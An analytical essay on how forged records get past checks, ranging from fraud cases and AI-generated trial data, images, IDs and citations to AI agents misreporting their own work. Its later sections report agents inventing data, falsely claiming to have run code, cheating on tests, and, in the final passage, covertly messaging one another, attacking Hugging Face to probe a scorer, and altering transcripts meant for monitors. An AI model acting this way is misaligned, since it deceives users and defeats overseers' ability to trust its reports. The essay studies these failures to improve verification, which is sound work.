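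The forger's main difficulty was that the check changed. Readers in 2012 saw a summary, and the false data passed. Once the file was public, its author could no longer correct the fonts unnoticed, and strangers could apply tests that nobody had used before publication. Posting data therefore commits a researcher to them, provided that independent copies survive. A forger who expects to post the data has to satisfy checks that may not exist yet. Vox's *Reconstruction*, an article in a university magazine, reports a Dutch case in which a posted table of answers from 274 employees led to an integrity complaint against a scientist who later lost his or her job.

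### The Imanishi-Kari notebooks

Physical notebooks can also contain unintended clues, but these can mislead. In 1986 the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari and several colleagues, including the Nobel laureate David Baltimore, published a paper on antibodies in genetically altered mice. Margot O'Toole, a junior researcher in Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, found notebook pages that seemed to contradict it. The dispute lasted ten years and reached Congress.

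Imanishi-Kari had stuck printed tapes from radiation counters into her notebooks. Document examiners from the US Secret Service compared the paper, ink and type of these tapes with dated tapes in other scientists' notebooks, and concluded that some were not from the dates on her pages. They also studied the impressions her writing had left on the sheets underneath to work out the order in which she had written the pages. Statisticians examined her handwritten counts and, according to Hartgerink, developed the last-digit test during this case.

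In 1994 ORI found her responsible for 19 acts of misconduct and proposed to bar her from federal funding for ten years. She appealed, and in 1996 a panel of the Department of Health and Human Services rejected every charge. The panel decided that ORI had not met its burden of showing that fabrication was more likely than not.

The panel did not think the tape comparisons were reliable enough to date the experiments. Imanishi-Kari had put parts of her notebooks together long after the work, so a page with the wrong date could result from disorganised filing. An uneven spread of digits did not prove that she had made up the data either, since people who copy and round genuine counts by hand may also favour certain digits. Some of the disputed data did little to help the paper, which made it harder to explain why she would have forged them.

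A machine had printed the tapes, but they were not an independent record because Imanishi-Kari kept them herself and nobody else held a dated copy. The examiners therefore had to infer dates from ink and paper. A witness who signed her pages every week could have settled when she wrote them, as cryptographic time-stamping can today.

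## False records that people make with AI

Courts, banks and newspapers trust some documents partly because they used to be expensive to fake. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argues that AI undermines this trust by making convincing documents cheap and abundant. The damage depends on what a checker compares the document with. If a medical record looks genuine, statistical tests may still find numbers that real measurements would not produce. Invented numbers can pass those tests too, so a checker may also need to confirm with the hospital that it treated the patients.

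### A clinical trial in a matter of minutes

In November 2023, Italian researchers published the results of a clinical trial that had never taken place, to show how easily AI could invent one. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for data comparing two kinds of corneal transplant. The data it invented covered 160 men and 140 women and showed better results for one operation. A real trial with 77 participants had found in 2010 that the two gave similar results for up to two years, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024). Giuseppe Giannaccare, the eye surgeon who led the research, said the model could produce convincing results in minutes.

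The journal Nature asked two biostatisticians, Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, to examine the data. Some patients' names did not fit their recorded sex, and too many ages ended in 7 or 8. Patients' eye test results before surgery were also unrelated to their results afterwards. Wilkinson still thought it seemed quite easy to make data that were at least superficially plausible.

*Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, a blog post by a researcher who later worked with the Italian group, found the dataset less convincing. A short script turned up seven flaws. No values were missing, which is rare in data from real patients. Surgeons had apparently performed routine operations at weekends, a suspicious number of patients were exactly 17 years old, and the scores for sharpness of vision took only five different values. The post did not count the missing link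 between vision before and after surgery as a flaw, because the researcher would not have expected a strong one. Statistics alone could not settle that disagreement, since it depends on how this kind of surgery affects eyesight.

Most of these flaws are easy to fix once somebody has listed them. Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, tested how well fixing them hides a forgery. In November 2024 they had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, invent 12 data sets for three imaginary eye studies. They ran 304 forensic tests on these and found 103 signs of fabrication, including mismatched names, weekend visits and wrongly calculated ages. They then wrote detailed instructions for avoiding such flaws and had a customised version of the model produce 12 more data sets. The same number of tests found 14 signs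 of fabrication in these, and four of the 12 passed as authentic.

The researchers knew which tests their forgeries had to pass, so we can learn little from their result about checks that a forger doesn't expect, such as the comparison of fonts in the car insurer's spreadsheet. The other eight data sets still had suspicious distributions or other problems, but a forger needs only one good data set. If a third of attempts pass and he can run the tests himself, he will need three attempts on average. He can also reuse the instructions for his next trial and share them. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so a current model would probably need less help.

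It is less clear how much AI adds to the temptation to forge records. Suppose a real trial takes 4,000 hours of work, a skilled forger with a spreadsheet needs 40 hours to invent one, and a forger with AI needs one hour. AI raises the saving by only about 1 per cent, from 3,960 hours to 3,999, because the skilled forger was already avoiding nearly all the work. In the deterrence condition, the chance of detection needed to stop the forger rises in the same proportion, for example from 50 to 50.5 per cent. AI makes more difference to a doctor who knows no statistics and would previously have needed an accomplice, who might have revealed the fraud.

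False patient data were a problem before AI. Editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined individual patients' data from 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed. They concluded that 44 per cent of the trials contained false data, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026). The editors may have asked for some of these data because they were already suspicious, in which case the rate among trials in general would be lower. According to the article, automated checks still miss most fabricated patient data, because the numbers can be statistically plausible.

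### Data that agree too well

Forgers who know little about a measurement can have AI invent the readings, but the AI can make mistakes too. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, had a language model write a program to generate readings from an electrical circuit, and compared its output with readings from a real one. In the invented data, voltage, current and resistance fitted Ohm's law with a typical error of about 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup> ohms, about what a computer's rounding would produce, apparently because the program had calculated one column from the others. In the real data, the typical error was about 0.006 ohms, because voltage and current were measured separately and each measurement had its own noise.

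A forger who knew about this flaw could remove it by adding a little random noise to each column. When the researchers gave the model the full experimental procedure, all its readings stayed below 0.3 volts, so they missed the range in which the real circuit behaved unusually. That mistake would have been harder to correct, because the forger would need to know what the experiment would have shown. The paper concludes that language models cannot produce valid data for truly new experiments, but one circuit is far too little evidence to establish that. Even if the conclusion is right, a reader may be unable to recognise the wrong result without repeating the experiment.

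Some protection against fake clinical trials does not depend on the numbers. As the blog post on the Italian data pointed out, an investigator would find no entry for the imaginary trial in any public registry and no backup of its data. A registry entry is easy to write, so its presence proves little, but a forger who forgot to register the trial before its supposed start cannot do so afterwards.

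Drug companies also send monitors to trial sites to compare the reported data with source documents while the study is running. Fossler (2026) describes a site that had stopped screening participants for drugs of abuse, although the trial required it. A monitor noticed, and the company told the FDA and excluded all the site's data. The site's own staff write many of the source documents, so these are not always independent evidence, and staff could now use AI to fill them in. If an outside laboratory does the tests, a monitor can ask the laboratory whether it received the samples.

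### Tables and images in published papers

Most readers of a scientific paper never see its raw data. For them, a forger only has to produce convincing tables and pictures.

In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) had GPT-4o write papers about imaginary experiments on language software, with tables of results. They showed three doctoral students 25 tables from these papers and 25 from genuine ones. The students scored 0.66 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three volunteers are too few to draw much of a conclusion from about experts in general. A statistical program that examined whole papers scored 0.987.

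The program relied mainly on another language model, which measured how predictable each table's headings and digits were, scoring the two separately. False tables tended to have ordinary headings but unusual numbers for that kind of table. Genuine tables also contained more numbers related by simple differences or percentages, perhaps because their authors were comparing methods.

The program's score fell to 0.883 on papers written by a newer model, GPT-5.2. Given one false paper and one genuine one, it would rate the genuine one as more suspicious about 12 per cent of the time, up from about 1 per cent. The program had been trained on GPT-4o's papers, so the drop may reflect its unfamiliarity with GPT-5.2's writing rather than better forgery. Neither model's papers were written to evade the program, as a determined forger's would be.

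Pictures may be easier to fake. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 52 images from published studies. These were photographs of tumours and western blots, in which darker bands indicate more of a particular protein. In April 2026 the researchers asked OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0, in plain language, to change what each image appeared to show, for instance by reversing a trend in the bands. Each forgery took 5 to 10 attempts on average and needed no retouching by hand.

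Twenty-four researchers with doctorates then tried to tell the forgeries from the originals. They were right 50.5 per cent of the time. They called 38.5 per cent of the forgeries fake and the same share of the genuine images, so their suspicion was no evidence that an image was forged. The best of three commercial detectors scored 0.79, and the worst did no better than guessing.

The researchers threw away failed forgeries before the test, so they did not measure how often a forger would succeed with any particular image. That matters less to a real forger, who can throw away failures too. Each forgery also started from a genuine published image, which an editor could in principle find and compare with the forgery. A scientist who altered an unpublished image from his own laboratory would leave no public original to find.

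Other kinds of scientific image seem just as vulnerable. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (2026) cites work in which researchers made convincing false microscope images in under an hour. When 250 scientists tried to pick out the fakes, experts were right 40 to 51 per cent of the time. The article also describes using Google's Gemini to write code in minutes that could smooth the results of long-term battery tests. A faster computer cannot shorten a genuine long-term test, which takes as long as the battery takes to wear out.

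Luo and colleagues want journals to require uncropped blots and time-stamped photographs, and to check the hidden data in image files. This would add to a forger's work for now. But the extra files would come from the same author, and a model that can alter a cropped blot may soon be able to alter an uncropped one. *Scientific slop* (2026), an opinion article about genomics, points out that real verification often requires raw files, instruments or biological samples, so it is slow and expensive. A second laboratory with a stored sample can run the blot again without relying on the first laboratory's picture.

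### Identity documents that fail up close

A passport or driving licence is harder to imitate than a blot because checks also cover its physical material. Issuers use special inks, tiny lettering and engraved portraits so that an ordinary printer cannot reproduce the document.

In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) tried to forge identity documents using publicly available image generators with no extra training. When asked to draw a document from scratch, the generators produced unreadable text and cartoonish pictures. Several added bears to Californian driving licences, presumably because the state's flag has one.

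He then made the task easier by supplying a clean template and asking ten models to show the document lying on a table or held in a hand. The models kept the layout and colours but distorted letters, smoothed away fine security patterns and sometimes got the size of the card wrong. When he asked for a new portrait, they also changed parts of the document he had told them to leave alone. Their imitation of laser engraving looked like a grey digital photograph.

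Vinogradov judged the results by eye and published selected examples, so he gives no success rate. His findings should reassure an official who holds the card under a magnifying glass more than a bank that accepts a photograph from a customer's phone, because, as he warns, blur and poor lighting hide the details that the models get wrong.

Forgers may not need a model that can draw a whole document. OnlyFake, an underground service, claimed to use neural networks to make pictures of identity documents, and according to media reports, some of them passed checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. Vinogradov thinks OnlyFake and a similar service more likely pasted new names and faces into ready-made templates, with AI playing a small part. If so, these forgeries were already cheap without generative AI, and they worked because the companies checked only how the documents looked.

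If the bank asks for a video of the owner tilting the card, it can see whether the hologram moves properly, at least until video generators can imitate that too. Vinogradov also recommends comparing the details with trusted data. A better picture will not help a forger if the issuing office tells the bank it has no record of the licence number.

### Receipts and daily allowances

Ordinary receipts have no hologram to make them hard to forge. Schneier on Security's *Faking Receipts with AI* (2025) recounts that forging one decades ago took special paper and a printer, and later took some skill with graphics. Now it takes only a request to an AI. Companies that sell expense software showed the Financial Times false receipts with creases in the paper, signatures, and lists of dishes that matched real menus. These companies profit from concern about fraud, but AI can plainly produce such receipts.

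The matching menus are a kind of external consistency that is easy to fake. Restaurants publish their menus, so a forger can copy them, just as Madoff's staff copied share prices.

Expense software often checks receipt images for hidden data showing that an AI program made them, but an employee can remove those data by taking a screenshot. The software therefore also looks for waiters' names and times that recur suspiciously often, and compares the receipt with what the employer knows about the trip. This should catch someone who claims for dinner in Paris on a day he was in Leeds. Someone who did go to Paris can still use a fake receipt to claim for a three-course meal when he only ate a sandwich.

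If employees have to pay with a company card, the employer can compare the receipt with the amount the bank recorded. Or it can stop asking for receipts and pay a fixed daily allowance. The employer then pays too much for some trips, but employees gain nothing by forging receipts. One reader of the Schneier post recalled that he had received such an allowance for many years and could keep whatever he did not spend. A flat payment like this is optimal in Lacker and Weinberg's model when a report costs nothing to falsify.

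### References to papers that do not exist

Experiments show what a forger could do with AI, but not how often people forge records with it. Invented references are easier to count than most forgeries because anyone can check whether a cited work exists.

Language models often invent references when asked for sources. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, researchers asked GPT-4o for reviews of research on three mental disorders. It supplied 176 references, of which 35 were invented. The rate was 6 per cent for major depression but 28 and 29 per cent for the two less familiar disorders. Thirty-three of the invented references came with a DOI, the permanent code that identifies an article online. In 21 cases the DOI led to an unrelated article, so a checker who tested only whether the link opened would have passed those references.

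In May 2026, The Lancet published the largest count so far of references to papers that don't exist. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led the study, which used a program to collect 125.6 million references from 2,471,758 biomedical papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026, according to HealthDay (2026). The program checked the 97.1 million references that had an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical research. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*.

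The share of papers with an invented reference rose tenfold, from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The steepest increase began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were spreading.

The true rate is probably higher, because the program left out the 23 per cent of references without a PubMed identifier, and an invented reference may well lack one. The team estimated how many of the flagged references were really false, but not how many false ones the program had missed, according to Practical Neurology. The team also could not establish why the false references were there, though possible reasons included deliberate misconduct, careless use of AI, and paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers).

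Most of the invented references seem to be due to carelessness. The affected papers averaged fewer than 1.5 invented references, while papers in the audit averaged about 50 references in total. Someone trying to deceive readers would have little reason to invent references, since they could easily copy real ones. In one article, 18 of the 30 references were false, which is harder to explain as a single mistake.

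The audit is therefore poor evidence of how many people forge results with AI. It is better evidence of authors skipping work that their papers imply they did. A reference suggests that the author has looked at the article, which is impossible if the article does not exist. An invented reference is like an entry of "SAT" for a room the operator never entered. The audit cannot count an author who has AI supply a list of real articles and reads none of them, because every article on the list exists.

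People disagree about whether an author who publishes citations invented by AI has committed misconduct, because a citation is not usually research data. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that publishing them can be misconduct if they serve as the paper's data. This could apply to a review whose evidence consists of other people's studies. A doctor who relies on the review faces the same risk whether its author was careless or lying.

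### Cheaper checking

The reference audit also supports one reply to worries about easy forgery, which is that AI makes checking easier too. Looking up all 97.1 million references by hand, at one minute each, would take one person about 800 years of full-time work. Topaz's program searched PubMed and three other databases, and used AI to tell invented references from real ones with shortened titles. The team also used Anthropic's Claude to help write the code, according to The Decoder.

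However, the program could catch false references only because libraries and publishers had already listed the real ones. The Decoder also reported that commercial language models are poor at spotting their own false references, so asking a model whether a reference looks right is a weak check. AI made it easier to consult the databases, but it cannot help in the same way with a record that nobody else has kept.

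The table compares how the forgeries fared.

| False record | Does it look genuine? | Do its details hold together? | Does it agree with outside records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient data | Yes | 4 of 12 improved data sets passed | A real trial should leave files at a hospital, and this one has none |
| Tables of results | Often, to three students | Usually not, according to a statistical program | Nobody repeated the supposed experiments |
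| Blots and tumour photographs | Yes, to 24 experts | The best detector was right in about four comparisons out of five | A stored sample could contradict them |
| Identity documents | Yes, in a poor photograph | No, if someone inspects the printing | The issuing office could contradict them |
| Receipts | Yes | Often | They can match a public menu, but not a payment that never happened |
| References | Yes | Often, including a working link | No, as a database search shows |

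AI checking helps most with records like references, which a computer can look up in a reliable list. It also suits bank payments and door records, if the checker can get them directly from the bank or the security department. It helps much less with patient data or blots when the checker has only the author's file.

Forgers can use the same checking programs. An author who runs a reference checker before submitting a paper will have to replace any invented references with real ones, which makes that part of the paper more accurate. A forger who runs a statistical test on invented patient data can adjust the numbers until they pass, but the data are still invented. Making a check public therefore does more harm for patient data than for references. The reference check also loses some value, because a list of real articles does not show that the author read them.

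Finding a false record also does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the affected articles. Perhaps nobody had told them about most of these articles. Topaz told ThePrint that most people assume someone is checking. For a careless author, both terms in the deterrence condition, the chance of detection and the penalty, had been close to zero, although the means of detection were cheap. His team recommends that publishers check every manuscript's references and recheck articles already in print.

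### More records than anyone can check

Easy forgery can also overwhelm the people who check records. Suppose a journal receives 500 papers a year and has the budget to investigate 50 of them, chosen at random. Anyone who submits a false paper has a 10 per cent chance of being investigated. If AI raises the number of submissions to 5,000 and the budget stays the same, that chance falls to 1 per cent, even if the false papers are no better than before.

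*Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an online survey that researchers expected to draw about 60 responses. They received 32 in the first three weeks, but in the fourth week, in the autumn of 2025, the total jumped to 2,334. The researchers suspected that AI had written most of the responses. Although the researchers were honest, strangers could have filled their records with invented people. The sudden jump exposed the problem, and a forger who sent two responses a day would have been harder to notice.

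Journals face a similar problem even when the data are real. In *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop* (2026), Barnett and Spick showed that AI agents could write a plausible new paper in 30 minutes by analysing public health data. They estimate that for some public data sets, mass-produced papers now outnumber legitimate ones by ten to one. Because the data are real and a checker could repeat the calculations, these papers may agree perfectly with outside records. They can still mislead, because a program that tries thousands of comparisons will find some striking results by chance. Some publishers have started to automatically reject papers based on large public data sets, which also shuts out honest researchers who use them.

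AI can also imitate the outsider whom a checker would ask. In early 2024, Hong Kong police described a fraud in which an employee joined what appeared to be a video meeting with senior colleagues and then approved large payments. Ferrara recounts that the fraudsters had assembled the meeting from public recordings. Equity Funding needed an accomplice in Chicago to answer its auditors, whereas software can now provide the face and the voice. Some checkers accept a conversation as confirmation, which weakens the rival view that the hard part of forgery is getting access to other people's records. But the fraudsters still had to control the call. If the employee had phoned a colleague on a number he already had, he would probably have reached the real person.

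False records made with AI also harm honest people. Ferrara expects that as false evidence spreads, people will find it easier to dismiss true evidence as fake. Barnett and Spick advise researchers to document their work by publishing their plans and code, and think journals should ask for proof that researchers did not produce the work instantly. But AI can also write plans and code in minutes, so they prove little if an author can produce them all at the end. Barnett and Spick also suggest making researchers register a plan before they get access to public data. That would stop an author from choosing the question after seeing the results, though they admit that a fraudster could register thousands of plans and publish only the ones that worked.

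## What AI agents report about their own work

In most of the forgeries described so far, a person chose to submit a false record and AI only wrote it. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a job and uses tools to carry it out. It often does the work and also writes the record of it.

An agent usually leaves both a report, which it writes at the end, and an execution trace, which is the log of commands, tool calls and outputs that the surrounding software captures while the agent works. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a payroll program and run its 40 tests, and the report ends with "all 40 tests pass". The trace shows that the agent ran the tests at 10:04 and two failed. It changed the code at 10:09 and wrote the report at 10:10 without running the tests again. The repaired program may well pass all 40, but no one had checked when the agent wrote the report.

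An agent can write in a second that it ran the tests, while running them might take an hour. If the user reads only the report, faking the test run takes almost no effort. If the user also checks the trace, which is a log written by other software, the agent would have to get a false test run into that log. The trace therefore works like the door records at nuclear plants, and it has a similar weakness. It shows that the tests ran, but an agent that wrote its own tests could have written 40 that pass whatever the program does.

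### Papers that left out how the work was done

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. The researchers invented a task that could not have appeared in either system's training data. The systems had to develop a method for predicting whether a row of coloured shapes satisfied a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

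In one experiment, the researchers secretly reversed 20 or 30 per cent of the answers in the test data. Even a method that had learned the rule perfectly would disagree with the reversed answers, so it should score about 80 or 70 per cent. A much higher score would suggest the system had looked at the test answers while developing its method.

The AI Scientist v2 made up its own data or used only part of the data supplied in five of its 20 runs, and its papers sometimes failed to mention this. Three of those five runs reported a score of 100 per cent and one reported 97 per cent, although the system hadn't looked at the answers. Agent Laboratory also made up data or used only part of it in two of its 20 runs, and disclosed this in neither paper. One of those papers reported a score of 66 per cent, below the ceiling of 70, so readers had no reason to suspect the score. Only the logs showed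 that the system had invented the data, and had done so to save time.

The researchers also tested how the systems chose which experiments to pursue and report. They collected sets of five finished experiments in which better training results came with better test results, then reversed the order of the test results. A careful scientist ignores test results when choosing among methods, because the best of many test scores is partly luck. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the experiment with the worst training results from the original sets, but it chose that experiment in 49 per cent of 200 trials after the reversal gave it the best test score. Agent Laboratory's share rose from 1 to 10 per cent. A reader who sees one good score in the finished paper can't tell how many others the system passed over.

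The researchers found no evidence that either system reported whichever of two measures made its results look better. Agent Laboratory's choice of measure depended heavily on which the instructions listed first.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested what a reviewer would need to see to detect four kinds of fault in research projects. They used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the reviewer and gave it 200 projects for each kind of fault, half of them faulty. It was right 51.4 per cent of the time when given only the paper, about the same as chance, and 74.0 per cent of the time when also given the trace and the code. Accuracy rose most for detecting the use of test data in training, from 45.5 to 80.0 per cent.

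The reviewer still wrongly accused 30 per cent of the sound projects. The test was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because every trace recorded the fault accurately. Some faults hardly ever occurred naturally, so the researchers inserted them into the code by hand and changed the traces to match. If an agent could alter its own trace, that trace could not be relied on to be accurate.

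### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Those systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested nine much newer agents on harder work. Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, supplied 15 unpublished ideas for following up existing papers, along with the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers restarted them up to five times if they stopped too early. The researchers also warned the agents in the instructions that their numbers had to match their logs.

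An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared each of the 135 resulting papers with the agent's code and logs. No paper met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity part of the assessment, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records. As an agent, Astra passed the integrity part on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents failed it on every paper.

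The judge applied about 18 integrity criteria to each paper, and a paper failed if it broke any of them. A failed paper was therefore not necessarily an invention. The average paper broke three or four of the criteria.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined what the failures were. Human annotators tried to trace 211 numerical results from a sample of the papers to the agent's files. They couldn't find proper support for 53. Of these, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to something else. For example, one agent had reported a standard deviation as an average error, and another had credited its new method with the score of the older method used for comparison. The other six had no source in the files, though some came from earlier publications.

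The judge's verdicts on all 135 papers show a similar pattern. Papers failed 52 per cent of the checks on whether the description matched the code, but only 1 per cent of the checks for results typed directly into the code. One agent claimed to have repeated an experiment from ten random starting points when it had used nine.

Finding a number from such a paper somewhere in the agent's files is weak evidence for it unless the checker knows which entry it should match. The files contain so many numbers that almost any value turns up somewhere. Searching them for every number in the paper would have accepted at least 87 per cent of the unsupported ones. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the genuine numbers slightly, 88 per cent of the altered values still matched an entry.

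Their own program compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the files. It also tests whether slightly different numbers would match equally well. The annotators agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications. But it could certify only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest were properly supported, so a journal that treated every uncertified number as false would make more false accusations than correct ones.

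The judge rated Claude Opus 5.5, one of the better agents, almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol for integrity, but the program certified only 14 per cent of Opus 5.5's numbers, compared with 63 per cent of Sol's. The judge had looked at only a few numbers in each paper. Opus 5.5 may have reported its main results correctly and been less careful with the rest, but the researchers did not label enough of its numbers to confirm this.

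### Developers' own measurements

In April 2025 the research group Transluce described a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that often claimed to have done things it could not have done. The model had no tool for running code, yet it told users that it had run programs, in one case on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users questioned these claims, it often made up more details to defend them. Transluce suggested several possible causes, including that OpenAI's software removed the model's earlier reasoning from later turns of a conversation, so the model could not refer back to it when asked how it had reached an answer.

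Developers now publish some measurements of this behaviour in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. According to *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide by the consultancy Digital Applied, Anthropic's card of June 2026 gives a rate of 4.6 per cent for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2 per cent for its older model Sonnet 4.6. This is a large improvement, but neither figure is the chance that a customer will receive a false summary. Such rates depend heavily on the tasks tested, because an agent that has completed an easy task has no failure to conceal.

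Anthropic has also given its models coding problems whose tests an agent can pass only by cheating, for instance by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model, cheated on 37.5 per cent of these problems, and on 20.0 per cent when told not to, according to *Section 4a*, a chapter of published notes on that model's card. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, cheated on 45.0 and 37.5 per cent respectively. An agent could cheat and then admit it, so these rates don't measure false reporting, but a user who saw only the test results would still be misled.

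Monitoring of real use produces much smaller numbers. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions, or to reach a service without permission, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses. Anthropic found no cases of the model evading oversight, though monitoring can count only behaviour that the monitors detect. It also found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

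OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a related behaviour, in which a model reasons about how somebody will grade or reward its answer. OpenAI warns in the card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Lee and colleagues, who are outside OpenAI, report that four of Astra's 15 papers failed on integrity. Astra was also the judge that passed the other 11.

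### Mistakes, rewards and lies

An agent can make a false claim about its work for different reasons. In a long job it may mix up two experiments, which is an ordinary error. Its training may have rewarded reports that looked complete, so it writes them whether or not the work is finished. Or it may have worked out that it skipped the test and written the report to make the user believe otherwise, which is deceit. In the payroll example the trace would look the same in all three cases, so comparing it with the report shows that the claim was unfounded, but not why the agent made it.

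The misattributed numbers look more like confusion than invention, because the agents had run experiments that produced them. One way to test this is to check whether the mistakes favoured the agents' own methods. Innocent mistakes should make an agent's method look worse about as often as better, while a habit formed by rewards should mostly make it look better.

Some cases are more than slips. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe an earlier study in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each data set. They mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of it.

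The best evidence of intent comes from the chain of thought, the text in which some models work through a problem before they answer. Halstead and Westover gave OpenAI's o3-mini tasks beyond its abilities, such as following a computer program step by step and reporting the result. Its chain of thought often showed that it was deceiving the user intentionally. They point out that when a model writes no such reasoning, a false claim of success could equally be a hallucination or an attempt to please.

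A plan to mislead in a model's chain of thought is strong evidence of deceit, but the absence of one is weak evidence of honesty because the reasoning a model writes down does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Developers who punish models for writing about deception could also produce models that deceive without writing about it.

Another approach is to find out what a model believes and then test whether pressure makes it say the opposite. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, another chapter of the same notes, reports that Claude Mythos Preview was honest in 95.4 per cent of cases on MASK, a test of this kind. MASK can separate lying from ignorance because it compares a model's statement with the model's own belief instead of with the truth. But a model that tells the truth about facts under pressure may still misreport a test it skipped. The notes also describe a check for models that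 claim to have tools nobody gave them, which is closer to what o3 did.

The evidence is weakest for distinguishing errors from habits that training has rewarded, since either can occur without a plan appearing in the chain of thought. Mythos Preview's results on the impossible problems help a little, because telling the model not to cheat reduced its cheating by nearly half. This suggests that many of those cases were not simple confusion.

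### A reviewer is not a witness

Few users will read a long trace themselves, so they may ask a second AI system to read it. Reading it is much quicker than doing the work. Lee and colleagues' agents spent 1,943 hours on their papers, and judging the papers took 63 hours, about 3 per cent as long.

But a second system that only reads the first one's files is a reviewer, adding an opinion about the existing records without making a new record of the event. It would make an independent record if it ran the 40 payroll tests itself on a clean copy of the program and the first agent could not alter its results. This would be a back-check, which takes about as much work as running the tests the first time. That may be practical for a payroll program, but the research papers took the agents more than 14 hours each on average, so repeating that work would remove most of the saving.

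A reviewer can also be wrong. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the evidence the human annotators had seen, it accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers, or 40 per cent. Adding a second reviewer with the same error rate would cut the share accepted to 16 per cent if the two made mistakes independently, but would leave it at 40 per cent if they made exactly the same mistakes.

Different models make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same answer. If a question has four options and the models pick among the three wrong ones at random, they will agree a third of the time. The study found that models' errors were correlated, and substantially more so among accurate models and among models that share a developer or underlying design. A user who replaces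 a poor reviewer with a better one may therefore get one whose mistakes are more like those of the agent it reviews.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a broader measure, which also counts questions that only one model gets wrong. Suppose two models answer 100 questions. Both are wrong on 12, giving the same wrong answer on six of those, and exactly one is wrong on another 18. They share 50 per cent of their errors on the older measure (six out of 12) but 20 per cent on the newer one (six out of 30). The newer measure is more useful for choosing a reviewer, because the models would disagree on the other 24 questions and a person could investigate.

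Exam questions are only a rough guide to how models audit records, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues made a closer comparison. They had Claude Opus 5.5 judge the integrity of 30 papers that GPT-6 Astra had already judged. The two models agreed on 22 papers, passing five and failing 17. Opus 5.5 passed seven that Astra had failed, and failed one that Astra had passed. Unrelated verdicts with the same pass rates would have agreed on about 17 papers. Some of that agreement must come from papers that really were good or bad. Nobody established the right verdict for each paper, so the comparison cannot show how often both models missed the same fault.

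Astra gave OpenAI's agents the best results, which could reflect bias towards its own developer's work. Anthropic's model also ranked OpenAI's agents first on the sample of 30, which provides some reassurance that favouritism doesn't explain the result.

A different kind of checker may be more useful than a different model. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested Opus 5.5 and their matching program on 129 results, 35 of which lacked proper support. Opus 5.5 wrongly accepted 11 of the 35, and the program six. Only one got past both, compared with about two expected if their mistakes were unrelated. The numbers are small, and Opus 5.5 was given only the entries that the program's search had found. Still, there is little reason to expect a program that compares labels word by word to accept the same false claims as a language model.

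### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

A second AI system is also a poor check if it can cooperate with the first. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes cybersecurity tests that OpenAI ran in July 2026 on tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through shared software. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two of the three investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third was on contract to it from Redwood Research.

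Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They looked for ways to make the automated scorer mark the tasks as completed, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also expected the scorer to read their transcripts, a form of execution trace, so they tried to change what the transcripts would contain.

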